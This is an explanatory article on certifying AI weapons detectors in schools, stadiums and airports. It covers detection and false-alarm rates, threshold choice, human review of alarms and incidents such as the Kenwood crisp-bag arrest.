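# Safety certification of AI weapons detectors and other probabilistic screening systems in public places

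## What the detectors do and what it means to certify one

An AI weapons detector combines a sensor with software trained on examples of weapons and harmless objects. The software estimates the likelihood that a person or bag is carrying a gun, knife or other prohibited item, and the system raises an alarm when the estimate is high enough. Schools, stadiums, hospitals, stations and airports use these detectors, largely because vendors promise to screen crowds without the queues caused by hand searches and older metal detectors. No US federal agency tracks how many schools have them, according to Blad's *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (2026). In March 2026, lawmakers in at least three states were considering bills that would require every public school to put weapons detection at its entrances.

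All of these detectors miss some weapons and flag some people who carry none. Certifying a detector means formally deciding, based on evidence, that a particular version meets a stated requirement. Some kinds of detector are much harder to certify than others.

### Gateways, cameras and bag scanners

A walk-through gateway screens people as they enter a building. The best-known model is the Express, made by the Massachusetts company Evolv. It was in over 800 US schools by late 2024, according to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Its towers emit extremely low-frequency radio waves, which magnetise metal objects or set currents flowing in them, according to a company health and safety leaflet (Evolv, 2022). A simplified model of the physics is m = M·H, where H is the magnetic field at the object, m is the object's magnetic response, and M,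 the "magnetic polarizability tensor", is a 3 × 3 array of numbers that depends on the object. The system calculates M from the measured response, then derives features that correlate with the object's volume, shape, conductivity and permeability (how readily the material magnetises). Software called a classifier then decides whether those features look more like the firearms and metallic bombs in Evolv's database or more like the keys, belts and laptops. The output is a red box on a camera image, which Evolv's *A Modern Approach to Layered Security Screening* presents as a guide to where staff should search.

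The gateway has a blind spot because it responds to metal, and the FTC alleged, as quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that it detects only metal. Because harmless metal can resemble a weapon, schools also report alarms on spiral-bound notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles, and officials in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, tell students to hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they walk through. A gateway covers only its own doorway. Blad recounts that a student shot and wounded four people in 2025 at a Dallas school with metal detectors at the entrance, after a classmate let him in through a locked side door.

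Camera software analyzes video from a building's existing security cameras. It searches each frame for the shape of a gun and, when it finds a possible match, sends a still image with a box around the object, along with the camera's location and the time. The main US suppliers include ZeroEyes and Omnilert. The software can detect only guns that are visible to the camera. According to ZeroEyes' *Frequently Asked Questions*, its product does not detect concealed or holstered weapons, and the gun must fill at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame, in adequate light. In a standard 1,920 by 1,080 high-definition frame, that is about 2,070 pixels, or a square about 45 pixels on each side.

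The third kind of detector analyses X-ray images or three-dimensional CT scans of bags. Airports call it an automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS). CASRA, a Swiss security research centre, compiled the fullest public survey, *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), from the answers of ten providers. The systems usually draw a coloured box around the suspect item on the operator's screen. Most compute a confidence score but do not show it by default. Detection is worse when objects overlap or when an item lies at an awkward angle to the beam. CT reduces both problems but has coarser resolution. The providers that disclosed figures claimed to detect more than 80% of almost every category of item, and guns slightly more often than knives, with false alarms below 5% on average. CASRA warns that each provider measured itself on its own set of items, so the figures cannot be used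 to rank the products.

The human role in bag scanning also varies. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), a screener must view every image of cabin baggage that ordinary X-ray equipment produces. If an explosive detection system produces the image, either a screener or the APIDS may examine it, and the screener must resolve any alarms the APIDS raises. When the APIDS examines the images, nobody has to look at a bag that raises no alarm. Gun-detection cameras work the same way. A ZeroEyes spokesperson told Undark, a science magazine, that the monitoring screens in its operations centre stay blank until the software finds a gun. Staff who see only what the software flags can dismiss false alarms but can't catch a weapon it missed.

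### One person, from sensor to police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was at the school holding a bag of crisps. The county's schools run Omnilert's software on more than 7,000 cameras. One of the cameras recorded him, and the software compared the image with its learned pattern of a firearm.

Such a comparison produces a score. The operator or vendor chooses a threshold, which vendors often call the sensitivity setting, and only a score above it raises an alarm. With a hypothetical score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, Allen's picture would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7. At 0.7, the system would also miss a real gun that scored 0.65.

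Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline of what followed. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two school safety managers and a county police official had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert, which under the written procedure should have closed the matter. But principals and other staff receive the same notifications "for awareness". At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* reports that armed police put Allen on his knees, handcuffed him and searched him.

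News coverage focused on the crisp bag, but the state's inspector general for education later found that the software had reacted to the movement of Allen's hand, according to The Baltimore Banner. The human check worked, which poses a greater problem for certification. Three reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes, but police still confronted the unarmed teenager seventeen minutes later. A certifier who examined only the software and its reviewers would have missed the failure, which occurred after the review.

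### How to count the errors

Five quantities describe how a detector performs. The table uses invented numbers for a venue that screens 10,010 people, ten of whom carry a weapon.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a weapon | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Carries no weapon | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Total | 509 | 9,501 | 10,010 |

The *detection probability* is the share of screened weapons that raise an alarm, for a stated set of weapons and conditions. In this example it is 9 out of 10, or 90%. A *miss* is a weapon that raises no alarm, and its probability is the remaining 10%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of people or bags without a weapon that raise an alarm, here 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that come from a real weapon, here 9 out of 509, or about 1.8%. The *base rate* is the share of people or bags screened that carry a weapon, here about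 0.1%.

Precision is the figure that surprises people. With D for detection probability, F for false-alarm rate and B for base rate,

precision = D·B / (D·B + F·(1 − B)).

When weapons are rare, B is tiny and the false alarms in the second term far outnumber the real ones. In a venue with a tenth as many weapons, the same detector's precision drops to about 0.2%. Precision therefore depends on the venue as well as the detector. The false-alarm rate also depends on the venue, though less, since a school full of laptops is a harder setting for a gateway than a concert crowd.

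When newspapers, regulators and vendors write "false alarm rate", they may mean a share of all scans, of harmless people, or of alarms. In the table, those shares are 5.0%, 5.0% and 98%. The first two nearly coincide only because almost everybody is harmless. In a staged test with 100 armed and 100 unarmed walkers, five false alarms would be 2.5% of scans and 5% of harmless people. Published figures often omit the denominator. The FTC wrote that one school's scanners reached "a 50% false alarm rate" after officials raised the sensitivity, without specifying 50% of what. A headline from the surveillance-industry publication IPVM puts Evolv's rate at 5 to 60%, and StateScoop reported that critics of a New York pilot cited its "high false positive rate". At the venue in the table, the FTC's 50% would mean 5,000 needless stops if it were a share of harmless people, but only nine if it were a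 share of alarms. The second reading is hard to believe, because it would mean that half of the school's alarms found real weapons.

A rate also has to be reported with the point in the chain where it was measured. ZeroEyes says it tunes its software to catch guns first and leaves its analysts to filter out the false positives, so the software's false-alarm rate will differ widely from the rate at which customers receive false alerts. Allen's case counts as a false alarm if measured at the software's output, but as a correctly cancelled alarm if measured after human review.

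Vendors prefer to publish counts of successful detections, but these don't show how likely a detector is to catch a weapon. ZeroEyes reports over 1,000 verified dispatches "of actual weapons", though Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that the company's spokesperson described more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". A school district in Rockford, Illinois, that spent more than $2.5 million on Evolv scanners recorded five knives found and repeated alarms on laptops, according to NBC Chicago. Calculating the probability of detection also requires the number of weapons missed, and a school usually learns of a miss only if somebody uses the weapon or a teacher happens to find it. The practical way to measure this probability is to send known weapons through the detector.

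### Two harms, and two disciplines

Two harms run through everything that follows. An armed person gets in, or an unarmed person comes to harm because of a false alarm.

In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife in his backpack through Evolv scanners and stabbed a classmate. That was a miss in the strict sense, because the weapon passed through the detector without raising an alarm. The January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is harder to classify. A 17-year-old killed a fellow student and himself in a school that was running Omnilert's software, but the company confirmed to Undark that the gun never came into view of a camera connected to the software. The shooting therefore doesn't change the measured detection probability, and a vendor could still truthfully report a high detection rate for visible guns. Because the harm to victims is the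 same in both cases, a certifier has to ask about coverage separately.

The Kenwood incident is the clearest case of harm from a false alarm. Milder harms include searches, missed lessons, and guards who stop taking alarms seriously.

Engineers distinguish safety, which deals with accidents such as a sensor drifting, a guard misreading a screen or a message reaching the wrong person, from security, which deals with deliberate acts. The difference affects how they can estimate risk. Past records can show how often a cable fails, but an attacker may seek out the conditions in which the detector does worst. If so, an average over test conditions overstates the system's performance.

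Missed weapons and false alarms can each involve both safety, which concerns accidents, and security, which concerns deliberate acts. In April 2024, a student carried a gun through metal detectors at a Dallas school and shot a classmate later that day. He brought the gun deliberately, but school police blamed "human error" for letting it through. False alarms are usually accidents, but someone who wants to cause disruption could trigger one on purpose. An assessment that covers only a detector's reliability, or only its resistance to attackers, is therefore incomplete.

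### What "certified" can mean

People use "certification" to refer to at least five different things. A laboratory evaluation measures how equipment performs against a standard under test conditions. An approval is an authority's permission to use the equipment. A certificate records an authorised body's formal decision that a stated configuration meets a stated requirement. A liability protection limits what a vendor may have to pay in court after an attack. A vendor's claim is whatever the vendor says about its own product, with or without evidence.

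Sellers do not always distinguish testing from certification. SeeTrue (2026), an Israeli maker of APIDS, announced in January that its software had received "certification" from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), whose member states test airport equipment in a shared laboratory programme. But ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that the evaluation "does not constitute an approval or certification", which are the responsibility of each state's aviation security authority. ECAC had only tested the software, though the test was demanding, and SeeTrue also held a Dutch national certification.

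Some genuine certificates do not cover how well a system detects weapons. The Evolv leaflet lists "certifications" for the Express gateway that cover radio emissions, electrical safety and hazardous substances such as lead. The US Department of Homeland Security's SAFETY Act designation, which both Evolv and ZeroEyes advertise, gives the seller legal protection in connection with acts of terrorism, but it does not give a school a published detection probability. Neural Insight's *Gun Detection & Visual Threat Response*, a reseller's page, lists the designation as "Federal liability protection", next to a promise that human review eliminates false alarms.

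Testing described as independent still needs scrutiny. Evolv advertised a report by a sports-security centre as third-party validation. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC's complaint alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove negative findings. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) now bars it from making claims about detection or false alarms unless it has tests or other evidence produced objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. The order regulates advertising and does not set a minimum detection rate for the product.

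The key word in the definition is *configuration*, which means the exact hardware, software version, settings and operating procedure that the laboratory tested. SeeTrue's entry in the equipment list of ECAC (2026) names two scanner models, version 41.11.0 of the algorithm, three types of plastic tray by part number, and a dated operating procedure. This strictness is hard to reconcile with machine learning, where vendors like to update often. The APIDS providers told CASRA that their products do not learn while in service. Some gave the good reason that nearly every bag is harmless, so software that learned from daily traffic might learn never to alarm. Customers can adjust the sensitivity of Evolv's gateway scanners themselves, so a school that turns the setting down after a week of laptop alarms is no longer running the tested configuration.

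A test result for one configuration still would not have exposed the weak point at Kenwood, which was who received notifications and whom they telephoned. Safety engineers use the term *hazard* for a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a cancelled alert that staff still believe. A *fault tree* is a diagram that works back from one unwanted event, such as armed police confronting an unarmed student, to the combinations of failures that cause it. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works forward, using a table that lists each way a part can fail and the effects of that failure. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place, so a stadium's safety case would be of little help to a school with an unwatched side door.

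## Choosing the alarm threshold when false alarms are costly

Every alarm threshold trades missed weapons against false alarms. Decision theory has a short rule for choosing the threshold, but finding the numbers to put into the rule is much harder than stating it.

### The curve and the rule

A laboratory can send many armed and unarmed people through a detector, record every score, and calculate the detection probability D and false-alarm rate F for each threshold. Plotting D against F gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nobody sets off the alarm, and ends at the top right, where everybody does. A detector that guessed at random would trace the diagonal. A useful detector's curve rises steeply at first, because the highest scores come mostly from weapons, then flattens as the remaining weapons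 become hard to tell from laptops.

The slope of the curve at any point equals the *likelihood ratio* of the threshold score at that point, which is how common that score is among armed people divided by how common it is among unarmed people. If 2% of armed people and 0.1% of unarmed people score within a narrow band, the ratio for that band is 20. Lowering the threshold from the top of the band to the bottom adds 2 percentage points to D and 0.1 to F, so the slope there is also 20.

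To choose a point on the curve, let C_M be the cost of a miss, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and π the base rate (B in the earlier formula for precision). The average cost per person screened is

cost = π·(1 − D)·C_M + (1 − π)·F·C_FA.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises D by ΔD and F by ΔF. That saves π·ΔD·C_M in misses and adds (1 − π)·ΔF·C_FA in false alarms, so it is worth doing as long as

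ΔD/ΔF > ((1 − π)/π)·(C_FA/C_M).

The left side is the likelihood ratio of a person's score, so the lowest-cost policy is to raise an alarm whenever it exceeds the right side. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) gives a similar condition for a medical test. A single score threshold can follow this rule only if the likelihood ratio always rises with the score.

If one person in 10,000 is armed, (1 − π)/π is 9,999. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 10, so the detector should alarm only on scores at least ten times as common among armed people as among unarmed people. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 0.1, so the detector should alarm even on scores that are up to about ten times as common among unarmed people as among armed people.

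That makes sense, though it seems perverse, given what the venue should do without a detector. At this base rate, searching everybody is better than searching nobody if a miss is more than 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. The detector is used to pick out a few people to search when the ratio is below 9,999, and to clear people the guards would otherwise have searched when it is above.

The simple formula assumes, among other things, that a correct alarm costs nothing, although a guard who stops an armed person may be in danger. The fuller version in *Fundamental Laws of Binary Classification* (2022) uses the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct alarm, and the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of correctly letting someone pass. That paper criticises the rule and notes that the costs and base rates people enter are often "educated guesses". Keeping the base rate and the cost ratio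 separate, as *Parametric ROC Analysis* does, helps because records of weapons found can inform the base rate, while the cost ratio is largely a value judgement.

A vendor's score also differs from the chance that a person is armed. If the hypothetical score of 0.65 from the crisp-bag example were an accurate probability in a test set where half the pictures showed guns, its likelihood ratio would be 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. At a doorway where one person in 10,000 is armed, the person in the same picture would have roughly a 1 in 5,400 chance of being armed.

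### A stadium with 60,000 visitors

Suppose 60,000 people come to a match and six of them carry a weapon. The gateways detect 90% of weapons and have a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. On average, they will raise 5.4 real alarms and let 0.6 weapons through. They will also raise 59,994 × 0.043, or about 2,580, false alarms. Precision is therefore 5.4/2,585, or about 0.2%, so guards will find a weapon in roughly one in 480 searches.

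The table compares this setting with three alternatives, including a hypothetical lower threshold that detects 98% of weapons with a 30% false-alarm rate. Losses are in units of one false alarm. The table assumes that a search always finds the weapon, which makes every policy that involves searching look better than it is.

| Policy | Needless searches | Weapons missed | Cost if a miss = 1,000 | Cost if a miss = 100,000 |
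|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search nobody | 0 | 6 | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| Search on alarm (90%, 4.3%) | 2,580 | 0.6 | 3,180 | 62,580 |
| Search on alarm (98%, 30%) | 17,998 | 0.12 | 18,118 | 29,998 |
| Search everybody | 59,994 | 0 | 59,994 | 59,994 |

If a miss costs 1,000, the higher threshold is cheapest and the lower one costs three times as much as having no detector. If a miss costs 100,000, the lower threshold is by far the cheapest, and the 90% setting costs slightly more than ignoring the detector and searching everyone. Engineers who inspect structures for hidden flaws know this effect. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) maps the combinations of detection and false-alarm rates for which the reading has no value because the best action is the same whatever the instrument reads. A certificate that gives detection and false-alarm rates therefore can't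 establish by itself that a detector is worth using at a given venue.

The threshold also determines how many staff are needed to check alarms. In a pilot on the Los Angeles transit system, the follow-up check took an average of 12 to 15 seconds per person, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. If the stadium's visitors arrive over 90 minutes, the 4.3% setting produces about 29 alarms a minute and requires six to eight searchers. The 30% setting produces 200 a minute and requires 40 to 50. If each alarm led to a proper bag search lasting two minutes, the stadium would need nearly 60 searchers at the 4.3% setting and about 400 at the 30% setting.

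### Published alarm rates

The 4.3% false-alarm rate comes from a trial in New York City in the summer of 2024, when police tested Evolv gateways at 20 subway stations over 30 days. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, they made 2,749 scans and reported 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. Police released a four-sentence statement that left out how long each screening took, how many officers it needed and how many riders refused. They also declined to say whether the knives were illegal or ordinary pocket tools.

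Those gaps limit what anyone can conclude from the pilot. The 118 false positives are 4.29% of scans and 91% of the 130 alarms. An opinion piece published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, used the share of alarms when it gave the "false positive rate" as 90%. Precision was 9% if all 12 knives count as weapons and zero if only guns do. City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* reports that the Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure". The absence of guns is weak evidence for that verdict, because if one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, 2,749 scans would meet 0.27 guns on average, and even a perfect detector would find none about three times out of four. Without a count of misses, the pilot also can't be used to estimate the detection probability.

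Baltimore City's schools, which are separate from the county district that includes Kenwood High School, have a much higher alarm rate. In the 2025–26 school year, officials told a city council committee that Evolv gateways at 27 high schools handled about 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30% raised alerts, nearly all of them on items such as laptops and drink containers. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 156 per school. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, the gateways had detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun so far in 2025–26. The district's figures are rounded and count entries rather than students, so a pupil who walks through twice may count twice.

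Even with perfect detection, an alarm this common is weak evidence that a person is armed. It multiplies the odds by D/F, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which cannot exceed 1/F. At a 30% false-alarm rate, that limit is 3.3, so if one student in 10,000 were armed, an alarm would raise the chance to at most about 1 in 3,000. At New York's 4.3% rate, the limit is 23.

Older records show similar results. Between September 2021 and June 2022, Evolv gateways in Dorchester County, Maryland, produced 250 false alarms for every real hit, according to internal records described in The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023). That is a precision of 0.4%.

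The newer evidence mostly concerns other products. Los Angeles Metro's pilot used OPENGATE, a gateway made by the metal detector manufacturer CEIA. From April to August 2025, its screeners handled 404 to 711 passengers per shift at four stations and found an average of two to six bladed objects per shift, plus one unloaded firearm over the whole period. It is debatable whether the blades should count as successful detections. Those found at one station included pocket knives, box cutters and multi-tools, and officers judged most of them to be no threat (LA Metro, June 2025 board report). Counting every blade as a weapon raises a venue's reported precision without making anyone safer.

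TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off an experimental detector that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for weapons, after it kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and the superintendent said the system was "not near" that. The developer, CurvePoint, said the school was a test site rather than an operational customer. Accuracy was a poor target anyway, because a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate if one person in 10,000 is armed.

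### The missed knife and the change of setting

The best-known attempt to fix a miss by lowering the threshold was at Proctor High School in Utica. According to the FTC, officials raised the detector's sensitivity after the stabbing there on 31 October 2022, with a resulting false-alarm rate of 50%. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the rate doubled, which would put the earlier rate at about 25%.

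The Intercept gives a different order of events. It reports that a law enforcement officer had walked through the system twice with his service revolver at a parents' night earlier that month, and no alarm sounded. The school asked Evolv for help, and the company told it to raise the sensitivity to the highest level. The system then flagged a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb, and on 31 October it missed the knife. The school may have changed the setting more than once, in which case both accounts could be partly right. Sources also disagree on the knife's length. The FTC gives it as seven inches, while BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* gives more than nine.

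If the school had already raised the sensitivity when the knife got through, the higher setting added little protection against knives, despite the extra false alarms. A detector has a separate ROC curve for each kind of weapon. The curve for handguns may climb steeply while the curve for knives stays close to the diagonal, and moving the threshold changes neither curve. The superintendent told the BBC that the district's investigation had found the system "was not designed to detect knives". In earlier tests, Evolv's scanner had missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs.

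Evolv released a more sensitive setting for knives in 2023. According to the FTC's summary of its complaint, the company warned that the setting would still miss some knives, would cause more false alarms and might need extra staff. None of these accounts gives both a detection probability and a false-alarm rate for the same setting, so a buyer cannot plot even two points on the curve relating them. A certifier can fix this by requiring both figures for each weapon type at each setting customers can select.

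Utica replaced the high school's gateways with ten metal detectors but kept the gateways at its other schools. Staff at those schools later found three more knives, each after someone told them about it.

### What a false alarm costs

The mildest false alarm leads to a short conversation and a look in a bag. The office of Los Angeles County Supervisor Janice Hahn warned transit riders that anyone the sensors flagged would be questioned and have their belongings searched. Some people hardly notice this, but others feel accused. Civil liberties groups objected to New York's pilot on constitutional grounds.

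Staff are often the largest item in the budget. Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease on its Evolv gateways and $250,000 a year for the guards who run them, so the guards cost more than three times as much as the machines over the lease. In nearby Salt Lake City, the school board stopped paying for the extra staff after a year. Staff costs are partly fixed, since someone has to stand at the gateway even on a quiet morning, but a lower threshold means hiring more people to handle the additional alarms.

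False alarms also lengthen queues. At the Utah high school, a parent told KSL that her children had sometimes been late to class. In Hemet, California, students were walking back through the gateways two or three times, according to an Evolv email that The Intercept obtained. Queues can be dangerous because people waiting to enter a protected area are not yet protected. The men who bombed Brussels Airport in March 2016 struck in the departure hall, before the security check. A threshold that reduces the risk inside a stadium may therefore increase it on the pavement outside, which the simple cost formula does not account for.

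With camera software, the consequences can be much worse. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, describes how a middle school in Oviedo went into a "code red" lockdown when the software mistook a student's instrument for a gun. At Kenwood, a false alarm ended with armed police handcuffing a teenager. One average cost for all false alarms conceals such events, so it is better to write

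C_FA = c_search + q·c_police,

where q is the share of false alarms that end in an armed response. Suppose an armed confrontation is as bad as 5,000 bag searches. If one false alarm in 10,000 leads to one, the average cost is 1.5 searches. If one in 1,000 does, the average is 6 searches, and the cost-minimising cut-off is four times as high. The right threshold thus depends on the response procedure, and a venue that changes whom its alerts reach ought to work out its threshold again.

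False alarms affect some people more than others. Students carry much the same things every day, so a 30% alarm rate can mean that some students never set off an alarm while others, with an instrument case or a bulky laptop, set one off every morning. Money also influences where the detectors go. New York State reimburses school districts according to their poverty level, and Utica, a poor district, got back 93% of what it spent on its Evolv detectors. Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept that the group had often found such technologies worsened racial disparities. The article gives no alarm rates by race for any weapons detector, but a certifier could ask for them.

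Finally, false alarms wear down guards' attention. IPVM's *School Responds, Sues Evolv* calls "alert fatigue" a real problem in weapons screening. In the Hemet email, Evolv's representative advised staff that, to speed up the line, they "only need to clear the threat(s)" and did not need to work out what had caused the alarm. Guards who let people through without finding the cause may let through a weapon that the detector correctly flagged. Suppose lowering the threshold raises detection from 90% to 95%, but the extra work cuts the share of flagged weapons that guards find from 95% to 85%. The share of weapons stopped then falls from about 86% to 81%.

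### Working backwards from the price

The cost ratio is still unsettled. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) calls the choice of costs subjective and says there is no consensus on it. It notes that analysts commonly draw the whole ROC curve for that reason, but a venue still has to pick a point on the curve.

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, have long applied break-even analysis to counter-terrorism spending, notably in their book *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). The yearly benefit of a security measure is p·L·R, where p is the yearly probability of a successful attack without the measure, L is the loss from such an attack and R is the fraction of the risk that the measure removes. Since p is very hard to estimate, the analyst sets the benefit equal to the yearly cost C and solves for it:

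p = C/(L·R).

The question then becomes whether anyone believes the answer.

Granite's lease and guards cost about $320,000 a year. This calculation assumes that the money protects one school, that a shooting there would cause $50 million in losses, and that the gateways would remove 20% of the risk. The gateways would then break even if the annual probability of a shooting were 320,000/(50,000,000 × 0.2), or 3.2%, which is about one shooting every 31 years. The Intercept counts 46 US school shootings in 2022, and the country has roughly 100,000 public schools, so the average probability is about 0.05% a year. The break-even figure is about 70 times higher. At the average rate, the gateways would break even only if a shooting caused around $3.5 billion in losses.

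That calculation could understate the value of the gateways, because it ignores stabbings and threats they might prevent, and because a school where staff regularly find guns faces far more than the average risk. It could also overstate their value, because it leaves out the cost of false alarms, which belongs in C, and counts shootings that no doorway detector could have stopped, such as the one in Uvalde, Texas, where the gunman opened fire before he entered the school.

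A more basic objection is that these harms have no common unit. A student's death, a humiliating search and a late start to a maths lesson differ in kind and fall on different people. Many would find it offensive to state how many searches a life is worth.

The usual reply is that every threshold already implies an exchange rate between needless searches and missed weapons. At the stadium, moving from the 4.3% setting to the 30% setting adds about 15,400 needless searches and stops about 0.48 more weapons per match, or roughly 32,000 searches for each extra weapon. Officials who choose the 30% setting accept that rate whether or not they calculate it. They can ask parents or fans directly whether they would accept 32,000 extra bag searches to keep out one more weapon, without converting anything into dollars. Another approach is to cap one error, for instance at a false-alarm rate of 5%,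 and then detect as many weapons as possible within the cap. This still involves the same comparison, because the cap implies the exchange rate at the point where it meets the curve.

The reply supports openness but doesn't address fairness, because a burden that seems acceptable on average may fall mostly on students who had no say in it. An approving authority therefore has reason to require an estimate of the average burden, a written justification of the threshold, and limits on the worst outcomes, such as armed responses to unverified alerts.

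### Can a high false-alarm rate be worth it?

Supporters of sensitive settings point out that most gateway alarms end quickly. KETR's *Commerce ISD rolls out weapons detection as part of $500,000 security overhaul* (2026) reports that when Commerce, Texas, began using OPENGATE gateways in 2026, the school district's police chief explained that staff would find the cause of each alert and then let the student in. At 15 seconds per check, Baltimore City's 4,200 daily alerts would take about 17.5 staff hours, spread over 27 schools. If checks are that brief and polite, a district could reasonably accept many of them.

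The alternatives also raise false alarms. Evolv's sales document *Niagara Falls City Schools Says "Bon Voyage" to Antiquated Security Screening* puts the alarm rate of the district's hand-held metal detectors at 50%. AI detectors do find guns; Blad reports that in March 2026 Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old after one detected a loaded handgun in his backpack. Chuck Efstration, the Georgia lawmaker behind one of the proposed mandates, argues that nobody would leave a courthouse unsecured just because someone might leave a door open.

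Districts also claim that the gateways deter people from bringing weapons. Baltimore City's officials attribute their nearly empty weapons log to deterrence, and Granite reports a "strong correlation" between installing the gateways and a drop in weapons on campus. North Fort Myers Neighbor's *School district* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the school district of Lee County, Florida, presented three years of OPENGATE figures showing an overall fall in offences. Deterrence could be the largest benefit of screening, and the threshold calculation omits it unless the analyst allows for a fall in the base rate when screening begins. But a nearly empty log fits three explanations equally well: students stopped bringing weapons, they never brought many, or they carried them through undetected. Utica's three knives are a reason to take the last explanation seriously. Without data from similar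 schools that had no detectors, a before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish deterrence from a general decline.

Reassurance also has value, though it can mislead. Students from Apalachee High School in Georgia, where a gunman killed four people in 2024, told legislators that the detectors made them feel safe at school. *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that many respondents to a 2026 survey said safety technology made them feel safer. But a student in a video made by the Charlotte-Mecklenburg district said they knew no one would threaten them with "any sort of metallic weapon at all", which no detector setting could guarantee.

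The main argument against a low alarm threshold is that the extra false alarms sometimes bring little benefit. Utica got more alarms with no evidence of better knife detection, and Baltimore City spent more than $5 million on a system whose alerts had turned up one BB gun. A high false-alarm rate is defensible where tests show that the lower threshold catches more of the weapons the venue is worried about, guards still find the cause of each alarm at the busiest hour, and an unverified alarm cannot bring armed police. Gateways with enough trained staff can plausibly meet those conditions. A camera system that sends unverified alerts straight to the police would need a far higher threshold, because a false alarm could lead an officer to shoot someone.

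## How far human review of alarms can be relied on

Vendors often respond to concerns about false alarms by saying that a person checks each alarm. That reviewer is part of the system and makes errors at measurable rates. Let r be the share of true alarms that the reviewer upholds, and s the share of false alarms upheld. Review reduces the detection probability from D to D·r and the false-alarm rate from F to F·s. Since r cannot exceed 1, reviewing alarms can never raise the detection probability.

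At the hypothetical venue where ten of 10,010 people are armed, the detector raises nine true alarms and 500 false ones. If reviewers uphold 80% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, about seven true alarms and 50 false ones remain. Precision rises from 1.8% to nearly 13%, but the detection probability drops from 90% to 72%. A vendor who quotes the precision after review alongside the detection probability before review overstates the system's performance, because the system does not achieve both figures at once.

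### What each arrangement can catch

A guard at a gateway has an advantage over a remote reviewer of camera alerts, because a search produces new evidence. The guard can start at the spot marked by the gateway's red box, take the object out and hold it. The remote reviewer usually has only the picture that triggered the alert.

| Arrangement | What the person examines | Errors the person can catch | Errors that get past |
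|---|---|---|---|
| Guard at a gateway | The flagged person or bag, by hand | False alarms, once the guard finds the harmless cause | Weapons that raise no alarm; flagged weapons that the search fails to find |
| Remote centre for cameras | A still image, before anyone calls the police | False alarms on objects that are plainly harmless | Guns the software did not flag; harmless objects that look like guns |
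| Airport, alarm-only viewing | Images of flagged bags | False alarms | Weapons in unflagged bags; flagged weapons that the screener clears |
| Airport, every image viewed | All images, with alarms marked | False alarms and some weapons the software missed | Weapons that both the software and the screener miss |

In the first three arrangements, reviewers have nothing to review when a weapon raises no alarm, so better training and extra reviewers don't reduce these misses. If the software detects 90% of weapons, even perfect reviewers let the other 10% through. Randomly searching one in twenty unflagged people would recover at most a twentieth of the missed weapons, or 0.5% of all weapons.

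### Why people overlook rare weapons

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 observers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When common and rare kinds of target were mixed, observers missed 11% of the most common kind and 52% of the rarest. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with X-ray images of bags, and misses rose from 20% at 50% prevalence to 46% at 2%. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the effect in new US airport screeners too, so training does not remove it.

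When targets are rare, observers usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer detections. According to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), this suggests that they demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up sooner on displays that seem empty.

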